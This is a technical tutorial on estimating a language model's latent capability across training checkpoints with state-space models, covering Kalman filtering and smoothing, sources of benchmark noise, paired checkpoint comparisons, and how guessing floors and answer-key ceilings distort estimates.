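# Tracking a Model's Capability Across Training Checkpoints with Nonlinear State-Space Models

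## What is being tracked, and what does a state-space model assume?

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many thousands of small steps. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Since each checkpoint is a complete model, developers can run it on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) and record the share it gets right. The scores of successive checkpoints form a learning curve, which helps developers judge whether training is still improving the model and which copy to keep. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) scored six language models on six benchmarks, at 61 to 94 checkpoints per model.

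Such curves are jagged. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. Scores on small question sets are much noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a 36-question set on which a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about 16 points either way. Peaks the practitioners had measured on this set were 7 to 11 points lower on 500 samples.

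A state-space model splits such a series into a hidden quantity that changes over time and an error in each measurement of it. Here the hidden quantity is the latent capability, the unobserved thing that the benchmark scores reflect. One equation describes how capability moves between checkpoints, and another describes how a score arises from capability. (The name also belongs to a family of neural-network architectures for language, whose purpose is unrelated.)

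### The state equation

As an example, suppose a benchmark of 400 questions is scored at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints of one training run. Capability at checkpoint t, written x_t, is measured in log-odds. If the probability of a correct answer is p, then x_t = log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm. A 50% chance is 0 on this scale, 60% is 0.41 and 90% is 2.20. x_t can take any real value, and the corresponding probability always stays between 0 and 1. Near 50%, one percentage point is about 0.04 log-odds.

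The simplest state equation is a random walk:

x_t = x_(t-1) + w_t

w_t is the process noise, a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and variance Q, independent from one checkpoint to the next. In the example, its standard deviation is 0.05 (about 1.25 percentage points near a score of 50%), so Q = 0.0025. Choosing Q is a separate problem, and for now we treat it as known.

Under this equation, capability is as likely to fall as to rise, and a change in either direction lasts, because nothing pulls x_t back to an earlier level. Changes also add up slowly, since many of them cancel. Over the 19 steps of the run, the net change has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √19 = 0.22 log-odds, or about 5 percentage points. A model that climbs steadily from 38% to 62% over the run gains 0.05 log-odds per checkpoint and 0.95 in all, which is more than four of those standard deviations.

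The local linear trend is the usual remedy. It adds a slope s_t, the expected gain per checkpoint, which may itself drift:

x_t = x_(t-1) + s_(t-1) + w_t

s_t = s_(t-1) + u_t

If u_t is always zero, the slope is constant and capability wanders around a straight line. A larger variance for u_t lets the rate of improvement change during the run. The equations are not specific to language models. *bssm* (Helske and Vihola, 2021) describes software for fitting models of this kind and illustrates the local linear trend with sixty years of temperatures in New Haven.

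How much of the old state carries over to the next step is also a modeling choice. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) tracks a model's ability at every step of reinforcement learning from its success rate on batches of training problems, and multiplies the old state by 0.82 before adding noise. After ten steps without new evidence, about 14% of a gain remains in the forecast. The method is meant to pick useful problems for the next step, where recent results matter most. For capability that builds up over a whole training run, a random walk seems the more natural starting point, though it is still an assumption.

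### The observation equation

In the linear version, the analyst converts each score to log-odds, calls the result y_t, and writes

y_t = x_t + e_t

where e_t is the observation noise, normal with mean 0 and variance R. For a score of 50% on 400 questions, the standard error of the raw percentage is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 points. Dividing by p(1−p) = 0.25 converts it to log-odds and gives 0.10, so R = 0.01. The equation assumes that scores are right on average, that the noise has the same variance everywhere, and that the errors of different checkpoints are independent. The second assumption holds only near the middle of the scale. The third is doubtful whenever all the checkpoints answer the same questions.

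The nonlinear version works with the count of correct answers directly. The count at checkpoint t has a binomial distribution with 400 trials and success probability

p_t = 1/(1 + exp(−x_t))

which is the logistic function, the inverse of the log-odds. The analyst no longer has to supply R, because the binomial distribution fixes the noise at every level of capability. In exchange, this version requires that, once x_t is fixed, the 400 answers are independent and each has the same chance of being right.

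In practice, the chance of success varies from question to question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the two-parameter logistic model from educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. The single-probability model still works as an approximation. If the chance of success on every question rises with ability, so does the average over questions, and x_t can stand for the log-odds of that average. Ranking checkpoints by x_t then gives the same order as ranking them by ability, but equal steps in x_t need not be equal steps in ability.

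Using a single number per checkpoint is a further simplification. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate single ability for each benchmark worked better than either an ability with several dimensions or one common ability across all six benchmarks. Duncun and colleagues use 32 skill dimensions for mathematical problems, but they do so to predict success on individual problems rather than to summarise a score. It is safer to read x_t as capability on this benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues estimate the ability of each checkpoint from its own answers alone. A state-space model adds a state equation, so each checkpoint's estimate also draws on neighbouring checkpoints.

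Neuroscientists used this pair of equations to study animals' right and wrong responses well before anyone applied it to language models. Smith and colleagues published their learning-curve analysis in 2004, and a page at MIT distributes software for it. *Hippocampal Lesions Impair Rapid Learning of a Continuous Spatial Alternation Task* applies the method to animals in a maze, treating each choice as a single right-or-wrong trial with an underlying state that follows a random walk. It cites the method's treatment of uncertainty as the advantage over a moving average. In *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus in the flexible adaptation*, Hasantash, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated learning curves for mice that reached about 90% correct after 36 trials in a maze, then had to learn again when the experimenters moved the reward to the other arm. A random walk can follow such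 a reversal because it doesn't assume improvement. The main difference for language models is that each step has 400 answers instead of one.

### Prediction, filtering and smoothing

With both equations in place, the question "how capable was checkpoint t?" has different answers depending on which scores the analyst uses. Each answer is a conditional distribution, that is, the probability distribution of x_t once certain scores are known:

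- Prediction: p(x_t | y_1, …, y_(t-1)), from the scores before checkpoint t.
- Filtering: p(x_t | y_1, …, y_t), from the scores up to and including checkpoint t.
- Smoothing: p(x_t | y_1, …, y_T), from all T scores, later ones included.

A filter suits a run in progress, because later scores do not exist yet. *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering and Smoothing* (2024) describes filtering distributions as mainly useful for forecasting and notes that filling in the past requires the smoothing distribution. To find when a gain occurred in a finished run, an analyst should therefore use a smoother.

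In the linear case with normal noise, all three distributions are normal, so a mean and a variance describe each of them completely. The prediction has mean m_(t|t-1) and variance P_(t|t-1), the filter has m_(t|t) and P_(t|t), and the smoother has m_(t|T) and P_(t|T). The Kalman filter computes the first two pairs in one pass through the scores. Under these conditions, it is the optimal estimator in mean squared error (Kullberg, Skog and Hendeby, 2023, *Iterated Filters for Nonlinear Transition Models*). The logistic link violates these conditions, so approximate algorithms are needed, most of them built from the same steps as the Kalman filter.

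### The Kalman filter

The filter alternates between two steps. The predict step carries the last estimate forward:

m_(t|t-1) = m_(t-1|t-1)

P_(t|t-1) = P_(t-1|t-1) + Q

The mean stays the same because the steps of a random walk average zero. The variance grows by Q because capability may have changed since the last checkpoint.

The update step brings in the new score:

K_t = P_(t|t-1) / (P_(t|t-1) + R)

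m_(t|t) = m_(t|t-1) + K_t (y_t − m_(t|t-1))

P_(t|t) = (1 − K_t) P_(t|t-1)

The difference in the second line is the surprise, the gap between the score and its forecast. The gain K_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise is added to the estimate. K_t is closer to 1 when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the score. The third line shrinks the variance by the fraction K_t. For a state with several parts, such as level and slope, the steps are the same but use matrices instead of numbers. *Numerically Robust Fixed-Point Smoothing Without State Augmentation* (2024) gives the matrix form.

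At the first checkpoint of the example, with no prior knowledge, the filter's standard error is that of the score itself, 0.10. It falls to 0.075 at the second checkpoint, 0.067 at the third and 0.064 at the fourth, and then hardly moves. At that point each predict step adds as much variance as the next update removes. Setting the two equal gives the steady-state variance

P = (√(Q² + 4QR) − Q) / 2

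With Q = 0.0025 and R = 0.01, the steady gain is 0.39 and P is 0.0039, which gives a standard error of about 0.062. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, reach the same formula for a firm that rates a deployed AI agent at regular intervals and models its reliability as a random walk.

Suppose the filter is in its steady state with a mean of 0, which is a 50% chance of success, and the next checkpoint gets 216 of the 400 questions right. That score is 54%, or 0.160 in log-odds. The filter moves its mean by 0.39 × 0.160 = 0.063, to 51.6%. The estimate therefore rises by 1.6 points when the score rises by four, and the rest counts as noise until later scores support it. The steady filter is an exponentially weighted average of the scores, with weights of 39% on the latest, 24% on the one before, 15% on the one before that, and so on. Smoothing a training curve with an exponential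 moving average is the same calculation with a gain picked by eye. The state-space model calculates the gain from Q and R and also gives a standard error.

The standard error also limits how far ahead a forecast is useful. Without new scores, the variance grows by Q at every checkpoint, so it is 0.0039 + 0.0025k after k checkpoints. After two and a half checkpoints, the forecast is no more precise than one fresh score. Zhang and Esposito apply the same reasoning to their agent and estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty is as large as the biggest change they observed from a software release. They call this estimate imprecise because a few abrupt movements drive it.

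A random-walk filter lags behind a steady rise in capability. Its forecast is always flat, so new scores tend to come in above it, and the filter closes only 39% of the gap each time. For a rise of d per checkpoint, the estimate settles 1.56d below the truth. In the climb from 38% to 62%, d is 0.05 and the lag is 0.078 log-odds, which is about two percentage points and larger than the filter's standard error. The local linear trend removes this lag because its forecast rises too, but it must also estimate the slope from the same noisy scores, which makes its estimate less precise. If the slope drifts with a standard deviation of 0.01 per checkpoint, the filter's standard error settles near 0.070 instead of 0.062.

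### The backward pass

The Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother starts where the filter stops. At the last checkpoint there are no later scores, so the smoothed estimate equals the filtered one. From there the algorithm works back one checkpoint at a time:

G_t = P_(t|t) / P_(t+1|t)

m_(t|T) = m_(t|t) + G_t (m_(t+1|T) − m_(t+1|t))

P_(t|T) = P_(t|t) + G_t² (P_(t+1|T) − P_(t+1|t))

The bracket in the second line is the smoothed estimate of capability at the next checkpoint minus the filter's prediction from checkpoint t. If the later scores put the next checkpoint higher than predicted, capability at checkpoint t was probably also higher than the filter estimated, so the smoother raises that estimate by a share G_t of the difference. In the steady state of the example, the share is 0.61. It is below 1 because part of the difference may be real movement between the two checkpoints. The third line adjusts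 the variance similarly. Its bracket is negative, so the smoothed variance is smaller than the filtered one.

One backward pass is enough because, if x_(t+1) were known exactly, the scores from checkpoint t+1 onwards would add no information about x_t. Deisenroth and Ohlsson (2018) derive the recursion from this property of the state equation in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Gaussian Filtering and Smoothing*.

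For the checkpoint that scored 54%, the filter estimated capability at 0.063. If the next checkpoint is the run's last and scores 54.5%, the smoother revises that estimate up to 0.091, or 52.3%. If the last checkpoint scores 50% instead, the smoother revises the estimate down to 0.048, or 51.2%. The later result changes how much of the 54% score counts as capability.

Scores from after a checkpoint improve the estimate of capability at that checkpoint because they provide evidence that the filter doesn't use. The improvement can be calculated using precision, which is one divided by the variance, because the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add. In the middle of a long run, the scores up to and including checkpoint t give a precision of 1/0.0039, or 256. The later scores give an estimate for checkpoint t+1, and carrying it back one step adds Q to the variance, which leaves a precision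 of 1/0.0064, or 156. The total precision is 412, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.049.

| Estimate in the middle of the run | Scores in use | Standard error, log-odds | Same, in points near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | that checkpoint only | 0.100 | 2.5 |
| Prediction | all earlier ones | 0.080 | 2.0 |
| Filter | earlier ones and its own | 0.062 | 1.6 |
| Smoother | all | 0.049 | 1.2 |

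Most of the benefit comes from the first few later scores. One later score reduces the filter's standard error from 0.062 to 0.055, and three reduce it to 0.050. The smoother's weights are symmetric, with about 24% on the checkpoint's own score, 15% on each neighbour and 9% on each of the next pair, so a steady climb causes no lag in the middle of a run. At the final checkpoint, which is usually the one developers most want to know about, the smoother can use only current and past scores, so the lag returns and the standard error is 0.062 again.

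A 95% credible interval contains the state with 95% probability, given the model and the scores. The filter's interval is the mean plus or minus 0.12 log-odds, which is about 3 percentage points near 50%; the smoother's is plus or minus about 2.4 points. Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value. Averaged over many runs, coverage is also 95% if capability moves and scores arise as the equations describe. Otherwise, it can quickly diverge from 95%. In the steady climb from 38% to 62%, the random-walk filter lags behind the true capability, so late in the run its 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 82% of the time.

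*A Linear Dynamical System Model for Text* (2015) points out that the variances in the linear filter depend only on the state-space model's parameters, not on the data. An analyst could therefore compute the standard errors above before scoring any checkpoints. With Q and R fixed, the interval is the same width whether a score matches its forecast or falls five standard errors away. If R omits a source of error, every interval in the run is too narrow, and the scores do not widen them.

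## Why does a benchmark score move between checkpoints when capability does not?

In the example, R = 0.01 came from the binomial formula, which treats the 400 answers at each checkpoint as a fresh draw. But developers give every checkpoint the same 400 questions, while the weights, the decoding (how the model picks its words) and sometimes the grading script change. When measuring a trend, it matters a great deal whether an error changes between checkpoints or stays the same for the whole run.

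| Source of error | Same at every checkpoint of a run? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | mostly, if the set is fixed | more questions |
| Randomness in decoding | no | several answers per question |
| Training wobble | partly, between close neighbours | averaging over checkpoints |
| Random seed and data order | yes | more training runs |
| Prompt format and grader | yes, until someone changes them | rescoring every checkpoint the same way |

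Training wobble is brief movement in the score caused by small weight changes between nearby checkpoints. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.

### Two parts of the binomial variance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score in two. Let p_i be the chance that a checkpoint answers question i correctly, and p̄ the average of these chances over N questions. Then

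p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ (p_i − p̄)² + (1/N) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

The left side is the total variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question. The first term on the right is the data variance, which exists because questions differ in difficulty, so an equally good set of different questions would have given a different average. The second term is the prediction variance, which exists because the model gives different answers to the same question on different tries. Dividing each term by N gives the variance of the score.

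Suppose a checkpoint has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the 400 questions and a 10% chance on the other half. The total variance per question is 0.25, of which 0.16 is data variance and 0.09 is prediction variance. As standard errors of the score, these are 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 percentage points. If a developer ran this checkpoint repeatedly on the same questions, the scores would vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The reruns would not reveal the data variance, because the choice of questions shifts every score by the same amount.

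Averaging four answers per question halves the 1.5 points of error from sampling answers but does not change the 2.0 points from sampling questions. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, mostly moves variance from the first term to the second, because each p_i moves towards 0 or 1. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total was about the same. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, a checkpoint should get the same score every time, and all of its binomial error is question-sampling error.

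Estimating the split takes several answers per question and care to keep prediction noise out of the data noise. With five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the plain estimate of the data noise in a comparison of two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions, because it counted leftover prediction noise as differences between questions. Wang gives a formula that subtracts this leftover noise.

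### What a fixed question set does to the smoother

A learning curve on fixed questions doesn't show data noise. If training had converged and decoding were deterministic, the curve could be flat, but a different set of 400 questions might still shift it up or down by two points. Wang therefore says that the training curve is not a valid measure of noise in theory, and is valid in practice only when prediction noise dominates.

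In log-odds near 50%, the half-easy, half-hard benchmark has a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.08 and a fresh error at each checkpoint with a standard deviation of 0.06. The two variances, 0.0064 and 0.0036, add up to the R of 0.01 that the analyst assumed. The errors of any two checkpoints then have a correlation of 0.64, however far apart the checkpoints are. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, give the variance of an average of N errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ:

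(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The derivation is for noise in the weights, but the arithmetic is general. If capability stayed constant and the analyst averaged all 20 scores, the standard error would be 0.022 with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.64 between errors, it would be 0.081, not much better than the 0.10 for a single score.

The smoother makes the same mistake in a milder form. Its weights sum to one, so the shared error passes in full into every estimate. The table compares the smoother's reported standard errors with the actual ones, in log-odds, in the middle of a long run with Q = 0.0025.

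| Smoother | Level: reported | Level: actual | Change over 10 checkpoints: reported | Change: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent binomial scores | 0.049 | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Shared offset plus fresh error | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

With independent binomial scores, the nominal 95% interval for the level contains the truth about 72% of the time. The interval for the change contains it about 98% of the time, so it is wider than necessary and some real gains go undetected. Training wobble reduces this excess coverage for changes. If wobble added a standard deviation of two points to each score, the variance that is new at each checkpoint would return to 0.01, and the binomial R would happen to be right for changes. With more wobble, the interval for the change would be too narrow as well.

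The simplest remedy is the second row of the table. The analyst adds a constant c for the question set,

y_t = x_t + c + e_t

gives c a prior variance equal to the question-sampling variance, and lets R cover only what varies between checkpoints. In the Kalman filter, c becomes a second part of the state that never moves. The scores cannot reveal c, since raising every x_t by some amount and lowering c by the same amount fits them equally well. Its variance therefore stays in the interval for the level and cancels from the interval for a change. To learn about c, a developer has to score some checkpoints on other questions from the same source. And if the claim concerns only these 400 questions, c can go.

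Treating the question-sampling error as constant across checkpoints is an approximation, because a gain in capability doesn't raise performance equally on every question. Suppose the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 20% on the hard half of the questions and stays the same on the easy half. The score rises by 5 points on average, and the gain varies across questions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The question-sampling error is then 0.25 points for the change in score, compared with 2.0 points for the score itself. Gains between early and late checkpoints may be more uneven than this.

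The other remedy is to model individual questions with item response theory, using 8,000 right or wrong answers instead of 20 scores. The question difficulties absorb the shared error, and the analyst can also handle questions added or withdrawn halfway through the run. Wang is sceptical of such models where prediction noise is high, because one noisy answer provides little information about a question. Twenty checkpoints provide twenty answers per question, which helps, but the model changes between checkpoints.

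Prompt format and answer extraction (the rule that finds the final answer in the model's text) also have a constant effect on the score until someone changes them. If a developer loosens the extraction rule halfway through training so that it accepts eight more answers per checkpoint, the score rises by two points and stays there. The smoother cannot distinguish this step from a lasting gain in capability. Regrading the saved answers from earlier checkpoints removes the step. Correcting for a changed prompt takes more work, because the developer has to rerun the old checkpoints.

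### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

For a change between two particular checkpoints, there is a simpler way to use the shared questions. Suppose that between checkpoints 8 and 12, 30 of the 400 questions turn from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The gain is 12 questions, or 3 points. With u the share that improved (0.075) and d the share that got worse (0.045), the variance of the difference on one question is

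u + d − (u − d)² = 0.119

Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points. An analyst with only the two percentages, both near 50%, would treat them as independent and get √(2 × 0.25/400), or 3.5 points. The same gain is 1.7 standard errors in the paired comparison and 0.85 in the unpaired one.

Only the 48 questions whose results changed help us compare the checkpoints. If neither checkpoint were better, each of these questions would be equally likely to have improved or got worse, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time. The paired comparison therefore doesn't establish that either checkpoint is better, but it does lower the gain needed for significance at the usual 5% level from 6.9 points to 3.4.

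Wang gives an example of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were scored as they trained on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. Run B's raw score was above run A's at every step. Resampling the questions separately for the two runs gave no meaningful difference. Resampling them in pairs gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints before pairing raised that to 3.5. Averaging helped so much because the paired data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. Pairing had cancelled nearly all the question-sampling error between these closely related runs.

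This may also be why one finding in *What Broke & Why* still held with 500 questions instead of 36. The version that was best on the small set was still the best of its family on the large one.

A paired test can show that one checkpoint beats another on questions of this kind, but the difference may come from a temporary fluctuation in the weights. *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) compared two checkpoints of a model for writing hardware code and found that pass rates differed markedly on nearly 15% of the problems, with as many getting worse as improving. If 15% of the 400 questions changed between right and wrong, half in each direction, the expected gain would be zero and the paired standard error would be 1.9 points.

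### How large the wobble is

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. Scores rose in the long run but fluctuated in the short run in every task category except machine translation. Answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong long after early training. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.5 points for mathematical reasoning, 2.9 for multiple-choice questions and 0.6 for the average over all categories. Some of this variation may be remaining trend rather than short-run fluctuation. Larger models' scores were not consistently more stable.

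Unlike decoding noise, wobble can affect many questions at once, because a single change in the weights can alter the answers to all of them. Scoring more questions therefore reduces the noise less than the binomial formula predicts. Heineman and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 30,000 machine-written questions and found that it had more noise between checkpoints than 300 questions from ARC Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC Challenge.

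The seed and the order of the training data are fixed within a run, so they don't make its curve jagged, and an analyst who only wants that run's trend can ignore them. They matter when the claim is about the training recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with greedy decoding on a fixed benchmark, changing only the seed. The spread between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the data order was the same and only the starting weights varied.

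Runs that share most of their history differ less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a run on three separate portions of data. Scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to 1.7 points, but the average over ten of them had a standard deviation of only 0.1.

### Reading the noise from the last checkpoints

Repeating a large training run to measure its noise is usually out of the question. Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure and trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten differing in the seed for the starting weights and ten in the order of the data. They define noise as the relative standard deviation of the final n checkpoints of a single run:

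noise = √( Σ (m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

where m_i is the score of checkpoint i and m̄ the mean of the n scores. Across benchmarks, this quantity went closely with the variation between seeds (R² = 0.82), between data orders (0.86) and between successive checkpoints over the whole run (0.95). For the seeds and data orders, they first averaged each run's last 20 scores, so that wobble would not inflate the comparison. The high R² values mean that a benchmark which is noisy in one way tends to be noisy in the others. They don't mean that the noises are equally large.

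This measure suits a state-space model on a fixed question set because it includes the error that is new at each checkpoint and excludes the error that all checkpoints share. To convert it to log-odds, the analyst divides it by 1 − p. At a score of 50%, noise of 2% is one percentage point, or 0.04 log-odds. The noise can be much smaller than the binomial formula predicts. Heineman and colleagues found a range of 1.7 points on ARC Challenge. Thirty independent draws from a normal distribution span about four standard deviations on average, so that range implies a standard deviation near 0.4 points. ARC Challenge has a little over a thousand questions, which gives a binomial standard error of about 1.5 points, and thirty independent draws with that error would span about six points.

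The noise also depends heavily on the benchmark and model size. Heineman and colleagues report the following noise levels for the OLMo 2 family of open models over the last 30 checkpoints, as percentages of the mean score.

| Benchmark | 1.5B parameters | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
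| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 25.0 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 |

The smallest model's values on mathematics are large partly because they come from dividing by a low mean. The estimates are also rough, since a standard deviation from 20 checkpoints has an error of about 16% even when the scores are independent, and Heineman and colleagues assume this independence when they choose n. Any trend left in the last checkpoints also counts as noise.

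*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of open models, used the method to decide which benchmarks to trust during development. It measured noise across the final 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B, and signal, meaning how far apart a benchmark puts different models, across ten outside models trained with about the same amount of computation. As a result, it moved from subsets of 1,000 questions to full question sets where these existed. In a similar analysis of midtraining, a later stage of training, it removed CruxEval from its group average because the noise in CruxEval would have obscured the results of the other benchmarks, but kept it as a separate measure.

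They dropped BoolQ. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, and the models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. If 60% of the correct answers are yes, always answering yes scores 60% and always answering no scores 40%, regardless of what the model understands. A slight shift in the weights can change hundreds of answers in the same direction, so the answers are far from independent and the binomial formula badly understates the noise. Heineman and colleagues report that BoolQ has low statistical variability but high noise between checkpoints.

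Screening benchmarks by whether their scores rise steadily is riskier. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, tracked a small Hindi model on ten benchmarks and dropped four, partly because their scores correlated poorly with the number of training steps. This removes noisy benchmarks, but also any on which the model didn't improve. A trend fitted to the remaining six is likely to look steeper than one fitted to all ten.

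### Why neighbouring checkpoints err together

Training updates the weights using one small random batch of data at a time, and each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes the late phase of training, when the weights are near a minimum of the loss, the error that training reduces. It models the weights as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which random kicks push them around and a steady pull brings them back. The pull acts gradually, so checkpoints saved close together are displaced in much the same direction. This correlation falls exponentially with the number of steps between them.

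If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints, 0.25 between checkpoints two apart, and so on, the formula in *MaP* implies that the average of five scores is only as precise as the average of 2.2 independent ones. Wang and colleagues argue that checkpoints saved billions of training tokens apart are nearly independent, but they infer this from the theory rather than measuring it. Where checkpoints are not nearly independent, a wobble that lasts for two or three of them appears in the random-walk smoother's estimate as a rise and fall in capability, unless the analyst models the wobble as a separate component.

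In the same theory, the variance of the weights is proportional to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and inversely proportional to the batch size. Wobble should therefore shrink when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, as they usually do. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured how much the weights of an image-generating model varied over 20 consecutive checkpoints. The variance was 7.16 at a constant learning rate and about 0.0007, some ten thousand times less, after the rate had decayed. Such tiny adjustments could hardly have moved the weights far, and fluctuations in benchmark scores may shrink much less. The hardware-code model kept changing its answers at a low learning rate, and Nishida and colleagues saw fluctuations to the end of pretraining. An analyst can use a smaller R in the decay phase, but should estimate it from the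 scores in that phase.

Learning-rate decay also causes a problem that no choice of R solves. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides as they move downstream, which raises the loss. When the rate falls, the weights settle near the river, and the lower loss reveals progress they had already made. If benchmark scores follow the loss, scores before the decay are lower than the same progress would give after it, so the wobble doesn't average out to zero. A rise during the decay is then a real improvement in the checkpoints, but the scores alone can't show how much of the underlying progress came earlier.

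## What does a score near its floor or ceiling reveal about capability?

A benchmark score changes little with capability when a model does little better than guessing or has almost solved the benchmark. This is called saturation, and it means that a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated capability. For example, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.04 log-odds near a score of 50%, but about 1 near 99%.

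### Adding a floor and a ceiling to the link

The link is the function that converts capability into the chance of a correct answer. The logistic link runs from 0 to 1, but many benchmarks have a narrower range. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right by guessing. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always knows the true answer scores about 95%. A link with floor c and ceiling d allows for both:

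p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−x))

With c = 0 and d = 1, this is the logistic link again. Test designers developed the curve for single questions, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the version with a floor to the expected score on a group of questions. One divided by the number of options is only a first guess at c. Land and Bikel point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) that the floor can be lower if a tempting wrong option draws models away from the right one.

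The slope of this link is

dp/dx = (p − c)(d − p) / (d − c)

which goes to zero at both ends.

### How much the questions reveal

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity. With enough data, the standard error of a good estimate is one divided by the square root of the information. For k correct answers out of n, the log-likelihood of x is k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to x is

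(dp/dx) × (k − np) / (p(1 − p))

and the Fisher information is the variance of this derivative. Since k has variance np(1 − p), the result is

I(x) = n (dp/dx)² / (p(1 − p))

The standard error of the capability is the standard error of the score divided by the slope of the link. For the plain logistic link, the slope is p(1 − p), so the information is np(1 − p). The table gives the results for 400 questions.

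| Score | Guessing floor | Standard error of score, points | Slope, points per log-odds | Standard error of capability, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.5 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 80% | none | 2.0 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 95% | none | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| 99% | none | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 32.5% | none | 2.3 | 22 | 0.11 |
| 32.5% | 25% | 2.3 | 6.8 | 0.35 |
| 27.5% | 25% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.92 |

As the score rises from 50% to 99%, its standard error falls to a fifth, while that of the capability estimate grows fivefold. A guessing floor makes capability harder to estimate than a ceiling of 100% does. Near either limit, the score changes little as capability changes, but near 100% the noise in the score also shrinks, which makes up for part of the loss. With 400 questions and a 25% guessing floor, the noise near the floor stays above two percentage points, because the number of lucky guesses varies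 between checkpoints however little the model knows. Such a test is most informative at a score of about 68%.

If a checkpoint gets 396 of 400 questions right, its score is precise to about one percentage point either way (a 95% interval), but the matching interval for capability is about one log-odds either way. A gain of one log-odds would lift a checkpoint from 50% to 73%, but here it would add only two or three correct answers. A run of scores near 99% is therefore consistent with anything from no progress to a great deal. If the checkpoint gets all 400 right, the score sets no upper limit on capability, so a symmetric normal interval describes the uncertainty poorly.

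The state equation can hide how little a score near the ceiling reveals about capability. At 99%, the observation variance R is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 in the middle of the scale, so the steady Kalman gain falls from 0.39 to 0.09. The filter's standard error is then 0.15, much smaller than the 0.50 for a single score. Most of that precision comes from the assumption that capability moves by about 0.05 per checkpoint, rather than from the new answers. If an analyst keeps R = 0.01 at 99%, the filter gives a standard error of 0.06, while its actual error is roughly 0.25.

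### What happens without the ceiling

Suppose 20 of the 400 answer keys are wrong, so that d = 0.95, and the analyst fits the plain logistic link anyway.

| True capability | Expected score | Estimate without a ceiling | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | −0.10 | |
| 1 | 69.5% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 93.3% | 2.63 | 0.38 |
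| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 | 0.19 |

True capability rises at a constant rate, but the estimate slows down and can never pass 2.94, the log-odds of 95%, so the model appears to stall. In the last row, the standard error is 0.22 with the plain link and 1.8 with the correct link. The plain link therefore gets the trend wrong and understates the uncertainty.

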